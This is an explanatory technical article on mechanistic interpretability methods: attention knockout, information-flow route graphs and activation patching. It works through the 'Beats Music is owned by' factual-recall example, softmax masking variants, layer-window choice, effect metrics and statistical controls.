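# Attention knockout and information-flow route graphs in transformer language models

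## How information passes between tokens, and three ways to trace it

Attention knockout and information-flow route graphs are two methods for tracing how a transformer language model moves information between parts of its input as it produces an answer. The transformer is the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model through its internal computations. In an attention knockout, a researcher blocks chosen connections between tokens while the model runs and measures how the answer changes. To build a route graph, the researcher runs the model without changing it, scores each connection by how much it contributed, and keeps the strongest. Activation patching, an older technique, replaces internal values with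 values from another prompt, and path patching does this only along chosen paths.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models recall facts. One of their example prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should continue with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and "is owned by" expresses the relation. The model predicts the next token from the last position, "by", which Geva and colleagues handle separately when they block connections.

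| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Beats | Music | is | owned | by |
| Role | subject | subject | relation | relation | last position |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model may split "Pietro Mennea" into four tokens, so a subject often covers more positions than it has words. For simplicity, we treat each word of the Beats prompt as one token.

### What the model computes

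A decoder transformer, the type that GPT models use, starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers from a learned table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. This way of describing the network goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

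$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{ff}_i^{\ell},$$

where the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's attention heads and of its feed-forward block. The vector at the top of the stack is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers have added on the way.

After the final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2). A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. These steps use only the vector at "by", the fifth position, so any information from "Beats Music" that contributes to the answer "Apple" must have reached that position beforehand.

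The feed-forward block, also known as an MLP, multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. It does this separately at each position. An attention head, by contrast, works with a reading position, which takes information in, and source positions, from which the information comes. The head multiplies the stream at the reading position by a learned matrix to get a query. From every position up to and including the reading position it computes a key and a value in the same manner, with two further matrices. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score, and a softmax over these scores gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights and passes the sum through an output matrix:

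$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $x_j$ the stream at the source position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write attention in this form because it separates two jobs: queries and keys settle where a head reads, while the value and output matrices settle what it copies. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

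No position can read a later one, so "Music" can take information from "Beats" but not the reverse, and "Music" is the only subject position that can hold the whole name. A head is also limited to reading what lower layers have written. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head may therefore have to compute something that an earlier position also computes, because the earlier position does so in too high a layer for the head to use.

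### Attention edges

Of these operations, only attention moves information between positions. The table lookup, the normalisation and the feed-forward block each work on one position at a time. In attention, the query comes from the reading position, and other positions affect the result only through their keys and values. So if every connection out of "Beats" and "Music" were blocked, in every head and every layer, replacing those two tokens with any other two-token subject would not change the model's next-token scores.

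In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a quantitative version of this. They study software that fills slots in a prompt, to find which inserted values the model's output uses. They show that a small change at a source position can alter a head's output at the reading position by at most the attention weight times a constant. The change can act through the value or the key, and the weight multiplies both effects.

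The argument fails for hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. These layers also carry information forward along the sequence, so information can still pass between tokens when attention is blocked. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the models that Xu and colleagues test, has 42 layers, of which 21 are state-space layers and only 4 are attention layers.

An attention edge is the connection through which a reading position takes information from a source position in one layer. It can refer to a single head or all heads together. Position $i$ has $i-1$ earlier positions to read from, so a prompt of $N$ tokens has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of different positions per layer. This count excludes each position's reading of itself, which moves no information between positions. The Beats prompt has 10 such pairs, a prompt of 15 tokens has 105, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500.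 Sliding-window layers have fewer because each position reads only from recent positions.

Counting heads separately makes the numbers much larger. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads, which gives 120,960 single-head edges for 15 tokens and about 575 million for 1,000. That is too many to test with a separate run of the model for each edge, so a researcher has to block edges in groups or find a score that covers all of them at once.

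### Direct and indirect transfer

Information about "Beats" can reach "by" in one step, when an attention head at "by" attends to "Beats". It can also pass through a relay token, as when "Music" attends to "Beats" in a low layer and "by" attends to "Music" in a higher one. If each layer's heads count as one edge, a 48-layer model has 48 direct edges from "Beats" to "by". In addition to routes with three or more steps, it has 3,384 two-step routes, since the relay can be any of the three tokens in between and the two steps can fall in any two different layers, lower one first.

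*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed treating each edge weight as the proportion of information that passes along that edge, multiplying the weights along each path, and summing the results over all paths. If "Music" takes 0.5 of its content from "Beats" and "by" takes 0.4 of its content from "Music", then "by" gets 0.2 of its content from "Beats" along that path.

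On Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues find that the direct route carries a median of 71% of the effect of removing an inserted value from the prompt. The rest travels indirectly, so a study of direct edges alone would miss it. The figure comes from prompts in software, and there is no particular reason to expect the same share for factual recall.

Even a direct edge can carry information that originated elsewhere. By the time attention moves information from "Music" to "by", the residual stream at "Music" may hold information from "Beats" as well as facts that the feed-forward blocks have added. An edge from "Music" therefore shows the position that information came from, but the information need not be about the word "Music".

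In the patching literature, the terms "direct" and "indirect" describe *effects* and have a different meaning. A head's effect is direct if its output goes straight to the final scores, and indirect if a later component, such as a feed-forward block, processes it first. Both kinds of effect can occur at a single position.

### Why a high attention weight is not enough

Attention weights are easy to obtain, but they don't show on their own how much information flows from each token, because each weight multiplies a vector that can be small. Suppose a head at "by" puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token and 0.2 on "Music", but the first token's vector has length 0.2 and the vector for "Music" has length 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 0.16 and "Music" one of length 0.2.

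This is common. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads, though it carries little information for the task. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open models, the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times smaller than a typical one in the same head. If a model adds no start marker, "Beats" is the first token, so it could get a heavy weight simply because it is a sink.

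However, sinks may affect what a head outputs. *Contribution Weights* (2026) set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Some head outputs that had pointed across or against the usual direction of the other tokens' values then aligned with it. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens. If that is right, the direction of a small vector matters as well as its length.

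Xu and colleagues prove that a head can have any attention pattern, however concentrated, and still pass on no information, either because its value and output matrices cancel what it reads or because a second head subtracts what it adds. A low weight doesn't show that an input is irrelevant either. They construct a head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, although a different input in the same position would receive nearly all the weight and flip the output. They found nothing so extreme in their data, where at least 11 heads of Qwen3-8B gave a weight of 0.01 or more to every input that the output used.

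Attention weights hold some evidence of which inputs a model uses, but extracting it takes more than looking for large values. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on the weights of individual heads, using labelled examples of used and unused inputs, and it beat seven competing methods on three standard transformers. Averaging the heads within each layer made it clearly worse. Correcting the weights for vector length, as the previous paragraphs might seem to recommend, did not help on Qwen3-8B. The classifier's success depended on identifying the heads whose attention to an input leads the model to use it.

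### Three questions about one edge

A researcher who wants to know whether the edge from "Music" to "by" matters could mean at least three things.

| Method | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | blocks the edge | Does the answer need this transfer? |
| Route graph | compares the vector on the edge with the sum it joins | How much did this transfer contribute? |
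| Patching | sends the vector from another prompt along the edge | What changes if the transfer carries different information? |

A knockout sets the edge's score to minus infinity before the softmax, so its weight becomes zero. To build a route graph, Ferrando and Voita (2024, *Information Flow Routes*) treat the whole run as a graph, with token states as nodes and the model's operations as edges. They credit each incoming vector with a share of the state it helps to form, based on how close it is to that state.

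In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on a second prompt, say "Old Navy is owned by", whose answer is "Gap", and saves an internal activation, such as the output of one head at one position. The researcher then runs the original prompt, swaps in the saved activation, lets the model recompute everything downstream, and measures the change in the output. A common measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Apple" minus the score for "Gap". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues list other sources for the replacement: an average over many prompts, a vector of zeros, or an activation from a noisy input. Zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use, which makes the results harder to trust. Activation patching measures a total effect because the change spreads through every later component. Isolating a single edge or route requires path patching.

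A toy case shows how the three answers come apart. Suppose the edges from "Beats" and from "Music" each deliver the same vector to "by", each vector adds 3 to the score for "Apple", and nothing else affects the scores for "Apple" and "Gap". A route graph credits each edge with half of the sum. Blocking one edge lowers the logit difference from 6 to 3. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "Apple" would fall from 99.8% to 95.3%, so the answer survives and neither edge looks necessary. Now patch one edge from the Old Navy prompt, so that it adds 3 to "Gap" instead. The logit difference drops to zero and the probability to 50%. (The example ignores the fact that blocking one token shifts attention weight to the others.)

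Patching can also miss effects that a knockout reveals. To the extent that "owned" carries only the relation, its vector is the same in both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing. Blocking it might still ruin the answer, because the model would lack the information about which fact to report about Beats Music. Patching would also miss the role of "Music" if the second prompt named another company that Apple owns, since the answer would be the same.

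Xu and colleagues found experimental evidence for these divergences. They took prompts whose outputs repeated an inserted value, and measured how well the effect of deleting the value distinguished it from unrelated text. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, deletion scored between 92.9 and 96.6 across four models. With two extra copies of the value in the prompt, it scored between 54.0 and 68.8, because the output still used the content but no longer depended on any particular copy. Xu and colleagues deleted text, whereas a knockout blocks edges, but the same reasoning applies whenever two edges carry interchangeable information.

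Ferrando and Voita show that contribution scores can identify attention heads that patching misses. They used a small GPT-2 model and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had used patching to find the heads responsible, comparing these sentences with contrasting ones that named three different people. The route graphs contained most of the same heads, plus several that patching had missed and that appeared in nearly every graph. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the scores for the contrasting sentences. They had contributed to both kinds of sentence, so comparing the two could not reveal them. Ferrando and Voita add that heads that read the previous token also matter for both kinds of sentence, and so are not specific to this task.

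## Running an attention knockout

An attention knockout requires two runs of the model on each prompt, one clean and one with the chosen edges blocked. Blocking them takes a few lines of code. Choosing the edges is harder, and so is showing that a drop in performance comes from losing those edges in particular, since blocking almost anything does some damage.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with prompts that the model answers correctly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who study models that take sound as input in *Direct or Mediated?*, point out that the effect of a block is hard to interpret if the model is already wrong. Geva and colleagues drew factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset and kept those that each model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for the 28-layer GPT-J. They checked only the first token of the answer, so "Wash" counted as "Washington".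 Because only correctly answered prompts are kept, the results may not hold for prompts that the model gets wrong.

Next, the researcher groups positions by role, because the fourth token can play different roles in different prompts. In factual prompts, the groups are the subject, the relation and the last position. For sound, Zhang and colleagues use audio tokens, prompt tokens and answer tokens. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies a model that chooses between named options. It defines ten knockouts and states the question each is meant to answer. For example, blocking the edges from an option's marker to the option's description tests whether the marker draws information from the description.

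The researcher then chooses a set of reading positions $R$, a set of source positions $S$, a set of heads $H$ and a layer window $W$. Writing $s_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$ for the attention score in layer $\ell$ and head $h$, the knockout replaces it with

$$\tilde{s}_{ij}^{(\ell,h)} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } \ell \in W,\ h \in H,\ i \in R,\ j \in S, \\ s_{ij}^{(\ell,h)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

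To block "by" from attending to "Beats Music", we set $R = \{5\}$ and $S = \{1, 2\}$. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives the blocked edges no weight and scales up the others so that they sum to one. Transformers already block attention to later positions in the same way, so the knockout only adds entries to an existing mask.

```
for each prompt that the model answers correctly:
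    R, S = reading and source positions in this prompt
    clean = run(prompt)
    for start in 1 .. L-k+1:               # L layers, window of k
        mask = zeros(L, heads, N, N)
        mask[start .. start+k-1, H, R, S] = -infinity
        blocked = run(prompt, scores + mask)
        effect[prompt, start] = compare(clean, blocked)
for each start: average the effect over prompts, with an interval
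```

If the model generates an answer of several tokens, the mask has to be extended to each new token. Every reading position also needs at least one unmasked source, or the softmax divides zero by zero. The first position can read only itself, so that edge has to stay unmasked.

Three checks catch most coding errors. An empty mask should reproduce the clean output. Blocked edges should have a weight of exactly zero, and each row of weights should still sum to one. Finally, swapping in another subject of the same length should not change the prediction when every edge out of the subject is blocked.

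Papers differ in how they name positions and number layers, so comparing their results requires checking both conventions. Geva and colleagues use "source" for the position that reads and "target" for the position it reads from, while Zhang and colleagues use "target" for the reading position. Layer numbers can also be off by one. In Geva and colleagues' notation, blocking at layer $\ell$ stops the attention heads of layer $\ell+1$ from reading the states that layer $\ell$ produced. *Deneb-Vritra* counts layers from zero.

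### Blocking before or after the softmax

The mask above acts before the softmax. Setting the chosen weights to zero after the softmax gives different results.

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their values are the numbers 4, 1 and 0. The clean output is 2.3. If we block the first token before the softmax, the other weights grow to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is 0.6. If we zero the first weight after the softmax, the others stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and the output is 0.3.

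If the blocked tokens held a total weight of $a$, blocking them before the softmax gives the same result as zeroing their weights after it and dividing by $1-a$. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives this relation for masks of any shape. The division rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, so *Mask2Cause* (2026) does not treat zeroing with rescaling as a separate method from blocking before the softmax. It compares its own masking with zeroing that leaves the remaining weights unscaled.

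Let $v$ be the blocked token's value, $a$ its original attention weight, and $m$ the weighted average of the remaining values. Zeroing the weight after the softmax changes the output by $-av$, which removes the token's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. Blocking the token before the softmax changes the output by $-a(v-m)$, because the softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens. In the example, the output falls by 2.0 when the weight is zeroed after the softmax and by 1.7 when the token is blocked before it.

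If the blocked token's value equals the attention-weighted average of the others, blocking it before the softmax changes nothing, however much weight it had. This is the simplest case of attention self-repair. Blocking an attention sink before the softmax, however, can change the output substantially even if the sink contributed nothing to it. For example, if a sink has weight 0.8 and value 0, and the only other token has weight 0.2 and value 1, the clean output is 0.2. Zeroing the sink's weight after the softmax leaves the output at 0.2, but blocking the sink before the softmax raises it to 1.

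This may explain why Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, whichever token was there. They attribute the effect to a positional bias in GPT-like models. When they repeated the experiment with the first position left open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%, though the same layers stood out. This check is worth repeating whenever the group of interest includes the first token.

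The size of the change inside one layer does not predict the change in the final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compared blocking attention before the softmax with zeroing the value, applying each to the first token in a model that controls a robot. Blocking caused the larger change within the attention layer on average, but it changed the robot's final action less in all 15 starting situations. Measurements within the layer did not support the explanation that the other tokens, with their increased weights, made up for the missing contribution. The comparison left out cases where the first token held more than 99.99% of a head's weight, because rescaling would then multiply the other weights by over 10,000.

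"Attention knockout" normally means blocking attention before the softmax. This keeps the weights summing to one, but it also increases the weights on tokens that the researcher did not mean to change. Zeroing weights after the softmax leaves those other weights alone, but the total is then less than one. Geva and colleagues describe a related method, which zeroes value vectors, as having the same blocking effect. Both versions do block the token's value, but the head's output can still differ by a factor of two, as in the first example, or of five. Running both is worthwhile when a conclusion depends on the size of an effect.

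### Choosing the layer window

Geva and colleagues block several consecutive layers because information blocked in one layer can still pass through another. If "by" can't attend to "Music" in layer 30, it may still do so in layer 29 or 31. They use windows of 9 layers in the 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of the depth in both. Zhang and colleagues also use 5 for their audio models. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that receive conflicting text and images, uses 3. *Deneb-Vritra* uses windows of 4, moved two layers at a time, and also blocks all layers at once.

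*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) compares window widths of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on a task of recognising speakers in video. Windows of 1 and 3 layers gave shallow, noisy drops because information could easily bypass them. With 11 layers, the drop from blocking the question spread over so many windows that it no longer showed the layer where this pathway ends. The study used 7 layers because 9 would have covered almost a third of its larger model, which has 28 layers, while the smaller model has 36.

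Both problems follow from which layers each window covers. Suppose a transfer happens only in layer 14. With a window of 5, every window that starts between layers 10 and 14 shows the effect, so it looks five layers wide. The true location is the one layer that all five windows share. Now suppose that layers 12 and 15 can each make the transfer alone. A window of 1 or 3 layers can't cover both, so it shows no effect. A window of 5 shows an effect only when it starts at layer 11 or 12. An effect that appears only above a certain width therefore suggests that layers several steps apart can each make the same transfer, although many small contributions adding up would look similar.

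Geva and colleagues tried window widths from 1 to 21 layers and found the same two sites of information flow at almost every width, with larger drops for wider windows. But in GPT-2, blocking information flow from the relation one layer at a time had no significant effect. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers. Someone who had tested only single layers might have concluded that the relation didn't matter.

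Researchers should therefore show the curves for at least one narrower and one wider window, and state which conclusions hold at every width. It helps to give the width as a share of the model's depth as well as in layers. Researchers should fix the main width in advance or choose it using separate prompts, because picking the width with the clearest curve makes the effect look cleaner than it is. On the horizontal axis, Geva and colleagues label a window by its middle layer and Zhang and colleagues label it by its first, so with 5-layer windows the same effect appears two layers earlier in Zhang and colleagues' plots.

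To find the layer by which information must reach its destination, a growing window of blocked layers is more useful than a sliding one. Blocking layers 1 to $\ell$ tests whether the layers above $\ell$ can still deliver the information on their own, while blocking layer $\ell$ to the top tests whether it has already arrived before layer $\ell$.

### Measuring the effect

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
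|---|---|---|
| Relative change in probability | (blocked − clean) / clean | barely moves while the model is very confident |
| Logit difference | right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score | misses a shift to some third answer |
| Accuracy | share of prompts answered correctly | changes only when an answer flips |

Geva and colleagues report the relative change in the probability of the predicted token. This measure doesn't require a wrong answer for comparison, but its size depends on the starting probability. In the earlier toy case, blocking one of two edges lowered the logit difference from 6 to 3 but reduced the probability of "Apple" by only about 5%. An equal further drop in the logit difference, from 3 to 0, would reduce the probability by 48%, to 50%.

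Averages of relative changes can mislead, because a probability can fall by at most 100% but can rise by far more. If a knockout lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.45 on one prompt and raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 on another, the average relative change is +25%, even though the average probability falls by 35%. It is safer to also report the change in the average probability, or to exclude prompts with a low clean probability.

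The logit difference has the opposite weakness. If a block lowers the scores for "Apple" and "Gap" equally and the model now predicts "the", the logit difference stays the same even though the model no longer gives the right answer. The result also depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison. When many tokens would count as right or wrong, a researcher can average the scores within each set. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measure how far a model has switched language by subtracting the mean score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French ones.

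In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang and colleagues devised a measure for cases where the text supports one answer and the image another. They keep only the probabilities of the competing answers, rescale them to sum to one, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They give the result a negative sign if the block moved the model away from the answer the instructions call for. For example, if that answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and its rival rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the result is −0.23. The measure excludes irrelevant changes, such as a different first word, but like the logit difference, it ignores probability that goes to other answers.

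Accuracy is the easiest metric to understand but the least sensitive, because a block can halve the logit difference on every prompt without changing any answer. Accuracy suits long outputs, for which one token's probability means little. Zhang and colleagues measured the rise in word error rate for speech transcription and the fall in multiple-choice accuracy for questions about audio. Reporting accuracy with a continuous measure shows both whether a block has an effect and whether that effect changes the model's answers.

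### Controls

A drop after a knockout could mean that the model needed the blocked information, or that the block disturbed the layer in a way that would hurt any prediction. *Deneb-Vritra* argues that knockouts need controls that block other kinds of edges in the same layers, because a knockout changes the computation but not the input.

The most direct control blocks edges to tokens that should be irrelevant. In *Instruction Anchor*, information from the text and image appeared to gather at the instruction tokens, but these tokens are also close to the answer, so their position could have explained this. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the words that specify which input to use with nearby words about the output format, such as a request to answer in one word. Blocking information flow to the words that specify the input had a large effect, while blocking it to the format words had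 little effect.

A second control blocks the same number of randomly chosen edges in the same layers, repeated many times to measure how large a drop random blocking produces. This control is uninformative if the random edges have almost no attention weight, because blocking them then does little, whatever they connect. Matching the total attention weight as well as the number of edges makes the test stricter. Short prompts have few edges to choose from. In the Beats prompt, for example, "by" has only four earlier positions to read from, and two of them are the subject.

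The researcher also needs prompts that weren't used to choose the edges, heads or window. If someone tests 1,000 heads and keeps the ten with the largest drops, some of those drops are due to chance and will shrink on new prompts. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), which replaces the outputs of attention heads with their averages, uses separate prompts for computing the averages and measuring the effect. It lists two controls as missing: replacing the outputs of an equal number of other heads in the same layer, and an intervention that should change nothing.

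Confidence intervals should reflect how much the effect varies between independent prompts. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, ran a patching experiment ten times with 1,000 samples each and reported a 95% interval for the average logit difference. The same approach works for knockouts. Different phrasings of one fact are not independent prompts, so the researcher should average over them before computing the interval. Neighbouring windows of width 5 share four layers, so three significant windows in a row may reflect a single effect.

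A sweep over layers involves many tests. A 28-layer model has 24 windows of 5 layers, so testing three groups of edges takes 72 tests. If none of the edges mattered, a 5% threshold would still give 3.6 significant results on average. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/m$, and counts every result up to that one as significant. For the p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three results are significant, but the fourth is not, although it would have been if tested on its own.

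### An example: "Cultural Binding Heads"

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used most of these controls in one study. They asked models questions such as whether a Chinese person, an equally experienced Caucasian American, or either one should present Feng Shui at a festival. In a matched prompt, one of the two people belongs to the culture in question, and the mismatched prompt replaces that person with someone from an unrelated culture.

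The score for each prompt is the log of the ratio between the probability of "either" and the combined probability of the two people. The drop in this score from mismatched to matched prompts measures how strongly the model connects the item with the identity. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the average score was 6.43 on mismatched prompts and 2.98 on matched ones, giving a strength of 3.45. Because the two prompts have the same layout, any general preference for option (c) largely cancels out.

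They then looked for heads where attention from the identities to the item distinguished matched from mismatched prompts, and found two or three per model. They blocked the related identity's tokens from attending to the item in only those heads. One control blocked the unrelated identity from attending to the same item in the same heads. The other repeated the main knockout in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times per model. The table gives the change in strength for the instruction-tuned models.

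| Model | Related identity blocked | Unrelated identity blocked | Random heads (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | +0.2 ± 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | 0.0 ± 0.7% |
| Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −0.2 ± 0.8% |

The edge control is informative because it keeps the heads, layers and item the same. If blocking simply damaged these heads, the strength should have fallen in both cases, but it rose slightly with the unrelated identity. None of the 400 random draws matched the main effect, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Floro and Benedetto picked their heads by how they attend to the item, and a random head may hardly attend to it at all. Random heads with similar attention to the item would have been a stricter test.

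The 847 pairs of prompts cover only 66 cultural items, so Floro and Benedetto averaged over each item, in line with the advice above. They then ran paired t-tests on the 66 averages, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across models. Results differed between items. For the Holi festival, the knockout reduced the strength in Mistral by 34%.

The weak point is the lack of held-out data. Floro and Benedetto acknowledge that they chose heads that distinguished matched from mismatched prompts and then tested them on the same distinction. As a partial remedy, they tested the same heads in the base models, before instruction tuning, and found reductions of 9% to 17%. But this test reused the same items, and in Mistral the 9% reduction is a change from 0.044 to 0.040. Choosing the heads on half of the items and testing them on the other half would have been more convincing.

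They also turned the knockout into a dial. With $o_{\text{clean}}$ for a head's normal output and $o_{\text{KO}}$ for its output under the block, they set

$$o = o_{\text{KO}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{clean}} - o_{\text{KO}}).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the full knockout, 1 gives the normal run, and values above 1 exaggerate the edge. If the edge matters in the way the knockout suggests, the effect should change steadily with $\alpha$. In the tuned Mistral model, the strength changed by −23%, −9%, 0%, +8% and +9% at $\alpha$ = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. In the tuned Llama model, it was 2% above normal at $\alpha$ = 2 but 2% below normal at $\alpha$ = 3, so exaggerating an edge does not always continue the trend.

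### Masking cached keys and values

When a model generates text, it usually caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This allows a researcher to start a knockout after the model has processed a passage normally, blocking later tokens from attending to that passage.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) uses this variant to test whether a model still needs access to an older passage. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention scores between the later tokens and the passage. The cache, the sequence length and the position of every token stay the same. As a control, the study masks an unrelated stretch with the same number of tokens.

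What a knockout tests depends on when the mask is applied. An ordinary knockout in every layer can stop all other tokens from reading the passage. Masking the cache leaves earlier computation intact, including any information that relay tokens have already picked up from the passage. If the answer survives, the later tokens did not need to read the passage directly, but the model may still be using its content.

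Overwriting the cache with zeros differs from attention knockout, and *Positions Are Not Facts* treats it as a separate intervention. A key of all zeros gives a score of zero, whose exponential is 1, so the token keeps some weight. If the exponentials of the three scores in the earlier example, with values 4, 1 and 0, are 5, 3 and 2, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Operation on the first token | Its weight | Head's output |
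|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| mask the edge | 0 | 0.60 |
| zero the value | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| zero the key | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| zero both | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Zeroing a token's cached value has the same effect as zeroing the attention weight on that token after the softmax, except that it affects every later token that reads the cache. In many recent models, several heads share one stored key and value, so zeroing the value affects all of them, whereas a mask can block a single head. Each condition needs its own copy of the cache, or changes from one will carry over into the next. The clean run should also use a cache, because computing a prompt in two stages gives slightly different rounding errors from computing it in one.

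## Where factual information moves

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find the layers in which the last position of a factual prompt receives the information needed for the prediction. They studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021 and are much smaller than the models in use today. But later studies of factual recall still mostly test their account, so we describe it in some detail before discussing how well it has held up.

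### The founding experiment

For each prompt, Geva and colleagues blocked three groups of attention edges into the last position, one group at a time. In "Beats Music is owned by", they blocked attention from "by" to "Beats Music", to "is owned", or to itself. They blocked each group across a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J.

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other earlier tokens in lower layers cut it by 35% to 45%. Those tokens mostly express the relation, so Geva and colleagues conclude that the last position receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

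Word order might have produced this pattern, since the subject opens some prompts ("Beats Music is owned by") and comes late in others ("The headquarter of WWE is in"). When Geva and colleagues analysed the two kinds of prompt separately, subject information passed to the last position in the same range of layers in both. Blocking the relation had a larger effect, over a wider range of layers, when the relation came first. They attribute this to GPT models' dependence on the first position, which belongs to the relation in those prompts. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, blocking the relation lowered the prediction probability by about 20% if the block included the first position and by less than 5% if it didn't. Both peaks remained when the first position was left unblocked, so the order of the two transfers still holds. The figure of 35% to 45% probably overstates how much the relation tokens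 themselves contribute.

In another test, on GPT-2, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to every subject position except one. The prediction usually stayed the same if the last subject token was left readable, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if only an earlier one was. In the Beats prompt, the model would need attention from "by" to "Music" but not to "Beats".

These knockouts show which positions the last position must attend to, and in which layers, but not what information it gets from them. The state at "Music" might contain only the company's name, many facts about the company, or the answer "Apple" itself.

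### The three-step account

Geva and colleagues explain recall in three steps, and knockout supports only part of the explanation.

| Step | What the model does | Evidence from knockout | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject enrichment | Early feed-forward blocks add related information at the last subject token | Only that the last position needs this token | Vocabulary projection; zeroing the output of sublayers |
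| Relation transfer | Attention brings the relation to the last position | Drop in earlier layers when the relation is blocked | Gradients |
| Attribute extraction | Attention heads in upper layers pick out the fact that the relation calls for | Drop in later layers when the subject is blocked | Vocabulary projection; head parameters |

The evidence for enrichment comes from vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, which converts an internal vector into scores for every token as if it came from the final layer. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for the subject "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". For each subject, Geva and colleagues measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words. At the last subject token, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they compared.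 The token vectors that enter the first layer reached only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J, even when using the token with the highest share in each subject.

To find the source of the extra information, they zeroed the output of one type of sublayer at the last subject token for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early feed-forward sublayers reduced the share of related tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that feed-forward sublayers do most of the enriching in that model. However, the measure counts related words rather than true facts. For example, the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

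To study the relation, Geva and colleagues add a gradient-based score that estimates how much the state at each token contributes to the answer. Relation tokens score highly only in the first few layers, while subject tokens score highly until about two thirds of the way through the model.

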